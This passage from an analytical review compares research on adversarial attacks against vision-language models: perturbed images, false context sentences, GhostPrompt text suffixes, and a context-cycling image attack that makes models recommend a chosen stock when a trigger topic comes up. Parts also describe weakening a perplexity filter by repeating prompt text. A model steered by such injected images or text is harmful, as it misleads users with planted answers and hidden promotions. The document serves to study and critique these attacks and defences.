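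*When Language Overrules* (2025), a study of how models divide their attention between text and other inputs, compared LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, before and after removing the images. It sorted the questions into five groups by how strongly the model's attention favoured text. The images lowered accuracy by 5 points in the group with the weakest preference for text and raised it by 20 points in the group with the strongest. Judging by this text-only test, a model can get a lot from an image while paying most attention to the text, so attention alone is an unreliable measure of whether it is ignoring the image.

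The losses were larger on VQAv2, which has more varied questions about photographs. LLaVA's score fell from 78.43 to 64.38 under normal PGD and to 51.22 under strong PGD. The attack targeted only the main object in each picture, and accuracy fell most on questions about that object, such as what animal or what colour it was. It fell much less on questions beginning with "is", "has" or "can", which Cui and colleagues say are usually about other parts of the scene.

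Their examples partly support this. After the attack, LLaVA described a photograph of an aeroplane as a psychedelic pattern with two Elmo figurines. It still answered correctly that the picture did not show a sunset or a seagull, but it got the plane's colour wrong. It also described a white cockatoo as a painting of a forest and called the animal a human, yet correctly said that it was white. An attack on the main object therefore does not always stop the model from recognising the object's visible attributes, and the model may still recognise other parts of the picture.

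Some of the correct answers probably didn't depend on the image. When asked why the cow was lying down, LLaVA answered "Resting", although it had just described the same image as a row of wooden benches. The question already mentioned the cow. Some correct answers to questions beginning with "is" or "has" were probably lucky guesses.

Guessing matters even more on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture and has equal numbers of yes and no answers. A model that guessed would score about 50%, so InstructBLIP's fall from 82.83% to 52.20% under strong PGD removed nearly all of its advantage over guessing, though Cui and colleagues count it as a 37% drop. By the same reasoning, LLaVA's fall from 85.55% to 58.97% removed about three-quarters of its advantage. The finding that models often still answer questions about unattacked parts of an image is plausible, but these tests make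 the models look more robust than they were.

### A false sentence before the question

Yang and colleagues ran something close to the missing test with a wrong description, although not on attacked images. Before they designed the Contextual-Injection Attack, they checked whether false text alone could mislead BLIP-2. They placed the words "This image shows" and a target word in front of each task prompt, so that a user's question about a cat might follow a statement that the image showed a dog. The sentence had these success rates:

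| Target word | Overall | Classification | Captioning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.744 | 0.859 | 0.750 | 0.622 |
| poison | 0.559 | 0.641 | 0.604 | 0.431 |
| bomb | 0.456 | 0.473 | 0.553 | 0.343 |
| fish | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.338 |
| sure | 0.118 | 0.216 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| unknown | 0.113 | 0.239 | 0.047 | 0.053 |

For "dog", the false sentence was about as effective as an image attack. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, images optimized under a single prompt reached 0.722 for the same word. Averaged over all six words, the false sentence succeeded in about 41% of trials and the single-prompt images in about 38%. The false sentence also required no gradients or access to the model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different photographs.

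The sentence worked poorly with "sure" and "unknown", perhaps because "This image shows sure" does not describe anything. Like the image attacks on BLIP-2, it worked less well for question answering than for classification.

Yang and colleagues do not report how often BLIP-2 gave these answers without the false sentence. Some of the photographs may have contained dogs, which would inflate the result for that word. A model would rarely use "poison" to describe an ordinary photograph, so the photographs are less likely to explain why BLIP-2 gave that answer in 56% of trials with the false sentence.

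A tendency to answer from the text could explain both this result and the one from Cui and colleagues. A prompt that describes the right object would help the model answer correctly about an attacked image, while one that describes the wrong object would lead it to answer incorrectly about a clean image. The two studies used BLIP-2 with different language models, so they don't show both effects in the same system. A direct test would give one model true and false descriptions of the same attacked images.

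### How far models trust text over images

*Words or Vision* (2025) later confirmed that when relevant text conflicts with the image, most of the models it tested usually prefer the text, a tendency it calls "blind faith in text". The preference ratio for Anthropic's Claude Haiku reached 87%. Open models had a stronger bias toward text than proprietary ones, and Claude Sonnet resisted misleading text best. Qwen2-VL-7B had a weaker preference for text overall but followed text more often when it was wrong (29%) than when it was right (13%).

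Text can have the same effect when it is part of the picture. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which seven models had to name the animal in a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written across it. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, both in English and in Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese. The test used one simple drawing, and a detailed photograph might have been harder to override. Swapping some of the labels on pictures of fruit had a smaller effect.

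Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, asked whether such results show a fixed preference for text or only that the text was more informative. They assembled 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers, and tested four open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages, both to varying degrees. The models moved towards the text's answer when the image was blurred, and back towards the image's when words in the text were replaced.

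The shift could be abrupt. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, Qwen3.5-4B tended to follow the image when inputs were clean. Mild blur was enough to make it rely more on the passage, probably because blur quickly makes small print unreadable. On photographs, the same model shifted more gradually.

Barua and colleagues then tried to predict each model's preference from its answers when it had only the text or only the image. Their formula adds three quantities:

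$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log odds that the model prefers the text's answer to the image's. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure the evidence from the text and the image, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference before it has either. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show whether the model gives one source more influence than that source's evidence justifies.

They fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then tested the formula on new questions where both were. It explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preference for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that always follows the more confident source explained only 45% to 61%. The models therefore seem to combine text and image instead of choosing between them. A model can give visual evidence more weight and still follow the text if the passage is clear enough. Barua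 and colleagues argue that stronger textual evidence explains much of the apparent blind faith in text.

The formula may also explain why BLIP-2 did better under a stronger attack. Suppose both weights are 1, the model has no prior preference, and the description contributes +2 in favour of "sheep". If a mildly altered image contributes −3 because it resembles another object, the total is −1, and the model gives "sheep" about a 27% chance against that object. If a stronger attack leaves the image resembling nothing in particular, the image contributes 0, the total is +2, and the chance rises to 88%. This is only an illustration, because the main experiments by Barua and colleagues used blur, while an adversarial image can give the model strong evidence for a wrong answer.

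*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models often favoured images over text, reversing their usual bias, when the supplied evidence contradicted what they had learned in training. In one example, a model answered according to a fact presented in an image but reverted to what it had learned in training when the same fact came as text. When text and image supported different answers, changing their order could change which one the model followed. It is therefore hard to predict whether a sentence of context, even a true one, will protect a given model.

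### One piece of text for many pictures

An attacker can also optimize the text instead of the image. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a prompt on a prompt-sharing website. The prompt ends with a suffix computed to produce a chosen reply. Users then combine the prompt with their own photographs, which the attacker has never seen.

The method reverses the roles in CroPA, which trains an image against hostile changes to the prompt. GhostPrompt trains the suffix $s$ against hostile changes $\delta$ to the image:

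$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta,\, [p, s]),\, \hat{y}\big) \Big]$$

where $[p, s]$ is the prompt followed by the suffix. The attacker alternates between updating the suffix to make the target reply more likely and changing the training images to make it less likely, using 20 images by default. Words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the attack adjusts a table of probabilities for the tokens at each position and chooses the most probable ones at the end. Two further losses make the suffix more fluent and more like a harmless instruction. The image changes serve only for training, and the finished suffix has to work with new photographs.

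The results on COCO for two of the five target replies are as follows. Each cell gives the success rate of the best competing method first and GhostPrompt's second:

| Target reply | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.36 |
| "I'm sorry" | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.32 |

The results for "I'm sorry" are more convincing than those for "Yes", because "Yes" is the correct answer to many questions about pictures and Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the models give the target answer without an attack. The advantage over other methods was large on three models but only three or four points on LLaVA, where the suffix failed about two-thirds of the time. Cui and colleagues also found that LLaVA relied least on the description alone, though they tested a larger version,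 and two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the suffix makes the model prioritize text over any visual input. They base this partly on a t-SNE plot in which the model's internal states for different images form a tight cluster once the suffix is present. But the plot uses activations for the first word of the reply, which would probably look similar whenever the model begins with the same word for any reason. A published suffix for the target "Yes" contains "Yes", "Tenyes" and "yesy" among unrelated words, so at least in this case, the optimization seems to have found a garbled way of telling the model what to answer, much as the false sentence about a dog does.

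Warnings in the prompt hardly helped MiniGPT-4, and the suffix still succeeded 58% of the time. A filter that blocks improbable text reduced this to 13%, but repeating the ordinary part of the prompt four times before the suffix raised it to 46%. Training the model on examples of the attack lowered the success rate from about 60% to 20%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from about 92% to 65%.

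The attacker normally needs the target model's weights. Zeng and colleagues say suffixes transfer poorly between models with very different designs and have limited success on commercial models such as GPT-4V. All four models in their main test date from 2023, so the experiment does not show how a current model would respond to such a prompt.

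## Does the gain come from context?

On BLIP-2, Yang and colleagues' Contextual-Injection Attack had a success rate of 0.835, compared with 0.675 for CroPA. The two attacks differ in more than their use of context, so the gap of 0.160 can't be attributed to context alone. Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of context by running their attack with only one kind of context at a time.

### One context at a time

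The success rate was 0.487 with image context alone and 0.447 with prompt context alone. Both rates are well below CroPA's and close to the 0.471 of the attack that uses several fixed prompts. Only the combination of both contexts beat CroPA. It helped most in question answering, where the single-context versions reached 0.314 and 0.308 and the full attack reached 0.719.

How to interpret these numbers depends on whether the single-context versions kept the answer loss, which has a weight of 1 − α in the total loss. Setting β to 1 or 0 removes one of the context losses but keeps the answer loss, unless α is also set to 1. The sample command that Yang and colleagues published with their code lets the user set both weights, so the program could presumably run either version. The paper describes each version as using only one kind of context, which slightly suggests that the answer loss was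 removed, but isn't conclusive.

If the attacks with context losses kept the answer loss, the natural comparison is the attack that optimizes the answer under one prompt, which reached a rate of 0.370. Adding image context raised that rate by 0.117, prompt context by 0.077, and both together by 0.465. The joint gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, so the two context losses would have to reinforce each other strongly. This would be fairly good evidence that context helps, but it would leave the reinforcement unexplained.

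If the attack on the image positions left out the answer loss, it produced the target word more often than an attack that optimized the answer directly under one prompt. This would support the idea that predictions at the image positions influence later answers. But the step from 0.487 to 0.835 would then add both the answer loss and the prompt loss, and the answer loss might account for most of the increase.

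The ablation lacks a run that uses only the output loss and keeps all other settings unchanged. The one-prompt attack only approximates this run, because it uses a real prompt, while the Contextual-Injection Attack apparently uses meaningless padding. An image optimized with padding cannot rely on the wording of a particular question, so the padding might improve transfer even without the context loss.

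### Weights, padding and step size

Yang and colleagues chose the weights α and β in trials with the target "dog". Their attack beat CroPA by 0.113 on that word and by an average of 0.162 on the other 20. Choosing the weights on "dog" therefore doesn't explain the advantage, although the paper does not report a similar search for CroPA's settings.

Trials that vary α are in principle the right kind of test, because setting α = 0 switches off both context losses and changes nothing else. However, these trials stopped at 600 steps, while the main experiment allowed 2,000. A result for one word in a short run would be weak evidence about the other words or longer runs.

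The padding matters more, since the choice of padding character alone changed the success rate by up to 0.071, almost half of the attack's advantage over CroPA.

The padding used in the main experiment is also unclear. The paper gives the same 0.835 for padding with "@" and for a setting with no "@" embedded in the text. The sample command uses a setting called "nofix", which may be the second of these. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which text filled the prompt positions, because the choice can change the result by several points.

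The step size may be another difference. Yang and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.05 and a perturbation budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. If both numbers use the same pixel scale, a single step can change a pixel by four-fifths of the budget. *Revisiting CroPA* used steps of 1/255, about one-thirteenth as large. Yang and colleagues do not report the step size for their CroPA runs, and large steps might suit one attack but harm the other.

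### How strong was the CroPA baseline?

Luo and colleagues measured much higher success rates for CroPA than Yang and colleagues did. Both groups used BLIP-2 with the same language model, a budget of 16/255 and the target "unknown":

| Attack | Luo and colleagues, one prompt | Luo and colleagues, ten prompts | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-P | 0.34 | – | 0.133 |
| Multi-P | – | 0.71 | 0.326 |
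| CroPA | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.555 |
| Contextual-Injection Attack | – | – | 0.816 |

Yang and colleagues do not say how many prompts they gave CroPA. Their result for CroPA is closer to what Luo and colleagues got with one prompt than to what they got with ten. With ten prompts, CroPA did slightly better in Luo and colleagues' tests than the Contextual-Injection Attack did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

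Part of the gap comes from the mix of tasks, because Luo and colleagues also tested questions written for each image, which are easier to attack. But the gap is just as large on captioning alone, where CroPA reached 0.84 in the original experiments and 0.435 in the later ones. Luo and colleagues accepted only exact matches, so looser scoring can't be the cause.

The two studies also used different photographs. If the later ones were harder to attack, they would have lowered the Contextual-Injection Attack's results too, and its advantage could be real. If CroPA had fewer prompts or an unsuitable step size, much of the advantage could come from a weak baseline. The low Single-P result supports harder photographs or an unsuitable step size rather than fewer prompts, because Single-P uses one prompt in both studies.

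The number of steps can also affect the comparison. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, CroPA passed a success rate of 0.6 after 500 steps, while Multi-P needed more than 1,000. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 steps but did not report how many each attack used or how long it ran. Their context losses should add little computation per step on models such as BLIP-2 with OPT, because the language model already computes predictions at every position.

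Chance is less likely to explain differences of this size. Luo and colleagues averaged three runs, and the standard deviation of CroPA's overall rate for "unknown" on OpenFlamingo was under 0.01. Yang and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

### Exact answers and keywords

Luo and colleagues require the output to match the target text exactly. Yang and colleagues do not say how close the match must be, but one of their published successes is "A dog in this image", which does not exactly match "dog". Their sample command sets an option called "check_keyword" to "dog". This suggests that they searched the output for the target word, but the option's name does not prove that they used this rule for the published rates.

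The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. The following answers are invented, for two attacks with the target "dog":

| Question | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main subject? | dog | dog |
| Describe this image. | dog | A dog in this image |
| What would you label this? | dog | dog dog |
| What is happening here? | a cat on a sofa | a cat beside a dog |
| How many chairs are there? | two | two |
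| **Exact match** | **60%** | **20%** |
| **Keyword match** | **60%** | **80%** |

Attack A does better under exact matching, and attack B does better under keyword matching. The keyword rule also accepts "a cat beside a dog", although the original cat is still in the answer, and it would accept "there is no dog".

Yang and colleagues published six pairs of outputs from the Contextual-Injection Attack and CroPA. Exact matching would accept five outputs from the Contextual-Injection Attack and none from CroPA. Keyword matching would accept all six from the Contextual-Injection Attack, but it would also accept CroPA's answer about a horse eating poison, so it does not necessarily favour the Contextual-Injection Attack. The Contextual-Injection Attack does better under either rule in these examples, but the researchers selected them to illustrate their method.

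The permitted answer length also matters. Some of the published outputs are ten words long, whereas *Revisiting CroPA* limited outputs to five tokens and set the software to prefer short ones. Longer answers leave more room for the target word, which can raise the measured success rate under keyword matching, but also for extra words, which can lower it under exact matching.

### An independent comparison

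*Revisiting CroPA* ran both attacks and obtained the opposite ranking. Both studies give results for "bomb" on BLIP-2 at 16/255:

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | *Revisiting CroPA* |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-P | 0.543 | 0.75 |
| CroPA | 0.707 | 0.843 |
| Contextual-Injection Attack | 0.936 | 0.420 |

CroPA and Multi-P both did better than in the 2024 experiment, but the success rate of the Contextual-Injection Attack fell by more than half. The mix of tasks cannot explain this drop, because the attack's success rate on classification alone fell from 0.990 to 0.473. Its average success rate over several target texts on BLIP-2 in the reproduction was 0.370, compared with 0.710 for Multi-P and 0.796 for CroPA.

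Stricter scoring may explain some of the fall. In the sample command from Yang and colleagues, the attack's target output is "dog dog". If the reproduction used the same pattern with "bomb", a successful attack would produce "bomb bomb", which would fail an exact match with "bomb". *Revisiting CroPA* does not report the target text, padding, weights or number of steps for its test of the Contextual-Injection Attack, so we can't tell whether this happened.

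The reproduction also reports a rate of 0.438 for "bomb" on OpenFlamingo, compared with 0.823 for CroPA. This result is hard to interpret because OpenFlamingo has no visual-token positions at which to compute the image loss, and the paper does not explain how the attack was adapted. CroPA's figures for this comparison may also contain copying errors.

In each study, the researchers' own method outperformed a baseline from another group. Researchers usually tune the method they are presenting more carefully, so both studies may underestimate the other attack. The reproduction weakens the claim that the Contextual-Injection Attack is generally stronger than CroPA. It does not show that context is useless, because it compares complete attacks and never tests the same attack with and without the context losses.

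A better starting perturbation, which has nothing to do with context at the language model's positions, raised CroPA's average on BLIP-2 from 0.796 to 0.921. Some of the baseline figures behind this average are doubtful, but the gain of 0.125 is not much smaller than the 0.160 by which the Contextual-Injection Attack beat CroPA in 2024.

### Five images instead of one

The experiments with demonstrations have a similar problem. When Schlarmann and Hein let the attacker alter four demonstrations as well as the query image, targeted success at 1/255 rose from 53.2% to 86.0% for the password sentence. The attacker then had five images to alter instead of one. At the 224 × 224 pixels that *Revisiting CroPA* used for OpenFlamingo, with three colour values per pixel, the count is

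$$224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528 \text{ values for one image}$$

$$5 \times 150{,}528 = 752{,}640 \text{ values for five}$$

An attacker with five times as many pixel values to adjust could do better even if demonstrations had no special influence on the model. The gain could therefore come from the role of the demonstrations, from the additional pixels, or from both.

The published results allow a rough comparison between making larger changes to the query image alone and making smaller changes to both the query image and the demonstrations. Changing every value in one image by up to 4/255 allows less total change than changing every value in five images by up to 1/255. Yet the larger changes to the query image alone produced the password sentence every time and the vaccination sentence in 89.3% of cases, compared with 86.0% and 23.2% for the smaller changes to all five. By this measure,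 allowing larger changes to the query image helped the attack more than also changing the demonstrations. Changing the demonstrations could still be useful in practice, because an attacker who has to keep every change nearly invisible may not be able to make larger changes to the query image.

A controlled experiment would keep the number of altered pixels fixed. One version could alter the whole query image, and another could alter a fifth of the pixels in each of the five images, with the same limit per pixel. A third could replace the demonstrations with four unrelated, uncaptioned pictures and let the attacker alter those. If these pictures helped the attack as much as real demonstrations did, the benefit would come from having more image input to alter, not from the examples showing the model the task.

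### What a fair test would hold constant

For the Contextual-Injection Attack, the existing formula is enough to set up the comparison. Four runs would use the same photographs, padding, starting perturbation, step size and number of steps, and differ only in the weights:

| Version | α | β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0 | any | $L_o$ |
| Image context | 0.6 | 1 | $0.6L_v + 0.4L_o$ |
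| Prompt context | 0.6 | 0 | $0.6L_t + 0.4L_o$ |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.36L_v + 0.24L_t + 0.4L_o$ |

The larger weight on the answer loss in the first run would not give that run an advantage. Each update uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a positive number does not change the update.

A fifth run could aim the image and prompt positions at an unrelated word, such as "lamp", while the answer loss still targeted "dog". If this helped as much as using "dog" everywhere, the benefit would come from disturbing the original content rather than from putting the target into the context.

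Repeating the runs with CroPA's ten prompts and adversarial prompt changes would show whether context still adds anything to a strong output-only attack. The researchers would have to choose the weights using target words that don't appear in the final test, run each version from several random starts, and score every output by both exact and keyword matching. They would also need to count how often the model gives the target answer for the unaltered photographs.

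The first run would be especially informative. If the answer loss with padding reached only about 0.37, as the one-prompt attack did, the context losses would account for most of the rise to 0.835. If it reached 0.80, most of the advantage over CroPA in the 2024 results would remain without those losses.

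## Does the attack survive a context it was not built for?

An attacker who knows the context in advance can include it in the optimization. If an application's demonstrations are public, for example, anyone can copy them and compute the pixel changes with them in the prompt. An attacker who posts an image for strangers to use, however, has to guess what else will be in the prompt. Some experiments give the attacker the demonstrations and others withhold them, which may explain part of the disagreement about whether context protects a model.

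### Two unexpected demonstrations

Luo and colleagues tested an attacker who had not planned for demonstrations. They built adversarial images for OpenFlamingo with no demonstrations in the prompt, then added two when they tested the images. The target was "unknown" and the budget was 16/255. *Revisiting CroPA* repeated the test. Each cell in the following table gives the success rate without demonstrations first and with two demonstrations second:

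| Task | CroPA, original | Multi-P, original | CroPA, reproduction | Multi-P, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.968 / 0.944 | 0.724 / 0.786 |
| Questions written for the image | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.988 / 0.994 | 0.874 / 0.942 |
| Classification | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.707 / 0.686 | 0.555 / 0.563 |
| Captioning | 0.34 / 0.26 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.420 / 0.030 | 0.285 / 0.001 |
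| Overall | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.54 | 0.771 / 0.664 | 0.610 / 0.573 |

In the original experiment, the demonstrations lowered CroPA's overall rate by 0.04, more than chance variation between runs would explain, since the standard deviation over three runs was about 0.01. CroPA lost 0.08 on each of general questions and captioning but gained 0.06 on classification. Multi-P did worse on every task, so CroPA's overall lead grew from 0.12 to 0.16. For the version of CroPA that updates the image and the prompt equally often, the overall rate fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and the classification rate fell slightly instead of rising.

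The reproduction found a larger overall drop for CroPA. About nine-tenths of it came from captioning, where both attacks almost completely stopped working. On the other three tasks, CroPA's rates changed by less than 0.03 and Multi-P's rose. CroPA's gain on classification did not recur.

*Revisiting CroPA* takes these results as evidence that CroPA is more robust than the baseline to a changed context. CroPA remained the stronger attack, but its lead over Multi-P shrank from 0.16 to 0.09. It started with more captioning successes, so it could lose more, and with two demonstrations few remained for either attack. The reproduction therefore doesn't show that CroPA is less sensitive to demonstrations.

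Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to demonstrations changing the conditions under which the model generates its answer. This applies to every task, so it doesn't explain why the attack weakened so much more on captioning in the reproduction. The form of the demonstrations might explain the difference. A picture with a full caption makes another full caption more likely than the single word "unknown", while a question with a one-word answer makes another one-word answer more likely, which could help the attack. This would fit the attack's collapse on captioning and Multi-P's gains on questions in the reproduction, but not the losses on general questions in the original experiment.

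The scoring may also exaggerate the effect on captions. Exact matching would count a caption such as "an unknown man on a beach" as a failure, so a success rate of 0.03 means only that the model rarely gave "unknown" as the whole caption. The other captions may still have been wrong, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted a wrong caption.

### When the attacker knows the demonstrations

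In one attack, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) altered only the query image and computed the changes with four clean demonstrations already in the prompt. This attack produced both target sentences at least as often as the zero-shot attack. Together with CroPA's losses, this suggests that clean demonstrations mainly hinder attackers who did not plan for them. An attacker who knows the demonstrations can adjust the pixels until the target becomes likely despite them.

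The comparison is weak because the two studies differ in almost every other respect. Luo and colleagues used one short target, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and many unseen prompts, and added two demonstrations. Schlarmann and Hein used two full sentences as targets, budgets of 1/255 and 4/255, and four demonstrations, and they scored the results more leniently. Any of these differences could affect how much demonstrations matter.

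Each study also lacks a result needed to compare it with the other. Luo and colleagues tested images built without demonstrations, but did not compare them with images built for the same two demonstrations. If images built for those demonstrations had also reached only 0.70, knowing the demonstrations in advance would not have helped. Schlarmann and Hein showed that an attack can succeed when the attacker knows the demonstrations in the prompt, but did not report whether the same image would still work if a developer replaced them.

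The hypothesis also needs qualifying, because unexpected demonstrations did not always hinder the attack. CroPA's classification rate rose in the original experiment, and Multi-P improved on both kinds of question in the reproduction. Demonstrations may weaken an attack that wasn't built for them most when they encourage a form of answer that the target doesn't fit.

### Moving the altered images

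The attacker may also have to guess where the altered images will appear in the prompt. *LAMP* tested the effect of position and found that success dropped slightly when the last two images were altered instead of the first two. This comparison is the test's clearest evidence because the number of altered images stayed the same. Success was also lower when only the first or last image was altered, but those results are less informative because the number of altered images changed as well as their position. The test did not include altered images in the middle of a sequence or separated by clean ones.

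One of LAMP's five losses is meant to make image order matter less. According to the extended version of *LAMP*, adding this loss to the other four raised the attack's success by 0.6 to 4.3 points across six models and five benchmarks. The loss seems to help a little, but these tests do not compare different orders of the same images, so they can't show that it makes the attack less dependent on position.

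The extended version also gives an example in which the researchers asked the attacked model which of two pictures showed the more economically developed place, then swapped the pictures. The model chose the same wrong picture both times, even though it was the first image before the swap and the second image after it. One example is little evidence, though, since a model might prefer that picture without any attack.

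LAMP fits the idea that planning for different contexts matters, because its training covers many combinations of images and text instead of one fixed prompt. However, any wrong answer counts as a success. If an attacker needs a particular sentence, the success rate might fall much more when the images move.

### Twenty-seven turns later

The best evidence on planning for varied contexts comes from Schlarmann and Hein's 2026 attack, in which the attacker's message appears only when the user raises a chosen topic. They vary the conversation's length while optimizing the image, a method they call context-cycling.

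The shortest training conversation contains only the opening question, its answer and the trigger question. Every five steps, the attack adds another unrelated question and answer before the trigger. When the conversation reaches eight turns, the attack starts again from the shortest version. Over 2,000 steps, each of the seven lengths gets about 285 steps. The added questions cover subjects such as budgeting apps, internet protocols and Thanksgiving food, and their answers are the model's normal ones, fixed in advance.

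The test conversations were much longer, with up to 27 turns and as many as 25 unrelated questions between the opening and the trigger question. In some, more than 10,000 tokens separated the image from the trigger question. The model also answered every question anew during the test, so the text in its context differed from the text used to build the image even when the questions were the same.

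Schlarmann and Hein tested the attack with three sets of 25 questions, and it still worked with the two sets that contained none of the questions used to build the images. The first set included the six questions used in the optimization. The second contained other questions on varied subjects, such as snooker and heat pumps. The third was a single conversation about planning a holiday, in which each question followed from the last.

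The models were the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Each was tested with four targets, which were a stock, a political party, a phone and the "Apple iCar", a car that does not exist. Every combination of model and target produced some successful images. Not every image worked, but an attacker can test many beforehand and post only the ones that do. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. Each target had only 20 photographs, so small differences between models or conversations would mean little.

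The attack also worked, though slightly less often, when Schlarmann and Hein reworded both the attacker's opening question and the trigger in three ways. Images built on Qwen3-VL also worked about as well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. Those tests changed the model as well as the conversation, but both models were closely related to Qwen3-VL.

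### What planning added

Schlarmann and Hein's full comparison on Qwen3-VL, with GameStop as the target, covered four versions of the attack:

| What the optimization included | Result in later conversations |
|---|---|
| The trigger question alone | Almost complete failure after the first turn |
| A normal opening answer as well | Improvement in very short conversations |
| A fixed eight-turn conversation as well | Considerable improvement at all lengths |
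| Conversations of varying length | Best results, especially after several turns |

This is a better test of planning than comparing CroPA with the 2023 attack, because the model, target message and number of steps stay the same. The gains also carried over to new conversations, so the attacker did not need to know the exact words that would come between the picture and the trigger.

The simplest version failed partly because the study defines success strictly and does not count images that reveal the target too early. In the holiday conversations, this version sometimes still produced the GameStop recommendation at the right time, but it mentioned the target too early more often than any of the other three versions. In some of its failures, therefore, the image affected too many answers. That is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it does not mean that a longer context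 had cancelled the attack.

When the target leaked into other answers, it usually leaked early. The rate of leakage hardly changed as conversations grew longer, so the attacks that did worse in long conversations must have become less able to produce the target.

The test for leaks checks only for words related to the target, such as "GameStop" or "GME", so it can miss other odd behaviour. In one conversation that counts as a success, the picture showed the Metropol Parasol, a landmark in Seville. When the user asked how to organize an email inbox, Qwen2.5-VL replied that this was not possible "using this picture" before giving ordinary advice. In the holiday conversation, it recommended Seville when asked about affordable destinations. Such oddities may be uncommon, since four people checked a sample of replies to the unrelated questions and 95.2% of their judgements rated the replies as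 helpful, but a user could notice them.

### Text after the image and examples before it

These results do not show that an attack would survive unexpected demonstrations equally well. In a conversation, the added text comes after the altered image. Each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so later questions cannot change the hidden states at the image's positions. Those same states are available for every later answer, and the attacker only has to ensure that the model still uses them when the trigger comes.

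Demonstrations come before the query image, so in a model that places visual tokens in the same sequence as the text, they can change the hidden states at the query image's positions before the user's question begins. The attacker's pixel changes may then have a different effect than they did during optimization. OpenFlamingo keeps image features outside the text sequence, but the text positions that draw on the query image still come after the demonstrations and depend on them. An unfamiliar demonstration may therefore weaken the attack more than an unfamiliar conversation would.

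The contexts differ in content too. A demonstration shows the model how to do the task the attacker is trying to disrupt, while a question about snooker gives it no example of a stock recommendation. Schlarmann and Hein also used only one image per conversation, so their experiment does not show whether a second, clean image would weaken the attack.

### A test that would separate the explanations

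To settle the question, researchers would need to run one attack with the same photographs, target texts and budget throughout, changing only the demonstrations. They would build one group of images without demonstrations, another with a fixed set of four, and a third with sets that vary during the optimization, as context-cycling varies the conversation. They would then test every group with no demonstrations, with the fixed set, and with sets not used to build any of the images.

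Researchers would have to vary the number, order and content of the demonstrations separately. They could shuffle the same four demonstrations to test order, and remove some or add more of the same kind to test number. To test content, they could keep four demonstrations but change the pictures, the caption style or the task. At least one target should be a natural caption and another a natural short answer, because with "unknown" as the only target, researchers couldn't tell whether demonstrations weaken the attack or merely favour a different form of answer. The tests should include current models that accept several images, since both the CroPA test and Schlarmann and Hein's test with demonstrations used OpenFlamingo, a model from 2023.

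If the fixed-set images worked with their own demonstrations but failed with new ones, a developer could gain some protection by keeping the demonstrations secret or changing them often. If the images built on varied sets also worked with new demonstrations, that protection would fail against an attacker who used such sets. If all three groups lost about the same amount of effectiveness whenever clean demonstrations were present, the demonstrations themselves would be protecting the model, whether or not the attacker knew them.

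## Defences and how far they have been tested

Yang and colleagues ran the Contextual-Injection Attack against models with no defence in place. There appears to be no later published test of a defence against that attack or against altered demonstrations. Defences generally get less attention than attacks. The survey by Jain and colleagues draws on 65 works about attacks and vulnerabilities and 23 about defences.

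The available evidence therefore comes from other attacks, most of which target only the answer or the image encoder. Many of these tests also use attackers unaware of the defence. An adaptive attack, which researchers redesign with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test. A defence can also make the model perform worse on ordinary images.

### Replacing a misleading example

Jeong tried to repair a context after an irrelevant picture and caption had dominated FROMAGe's answer. Jeong asked GPT-4 to find sentences that did not fit the story and write better ones, then had OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 draw a matching picture. The new picture and caption replaced the irrelevant pair.

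FROMAGe's captions could still be biased after the replacement. In the family story, GPT-4's new caption mixed the family with the football game, and DALL-E 3 drew both. Jeong also suspects that the difference in style between the generated picture and the photographs confused the model.

Deleting the football pair might have worked better, since FROMAGe had captioned the emergency story sensibly before Jeong added it. Jeong does not report testing this, or what happens when GPT-4 checks a story that needs no repair. He also expects the method to fail if irrelevant pairs outnumber relevant ones.

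This defence would probably miss the demonstrations that Schlarmann and Hein altered, because the captions still matched the pictures and the pixel changes were small. Replacing every demonstration would remove the changes, but a developer with clean replacements does not need the suspect images.

### Asking about one object at a time

Cui and colleagues designed query decomposition so that software can add a helpful description without knowing the right object, provided the possible objects come from a fixed list. The software asks LLaVA separately whether each object is present, adding a description of that object each time, and picks the object with the highest confidence. Because every candidate gets its own description, the added text does not single out the right answer.

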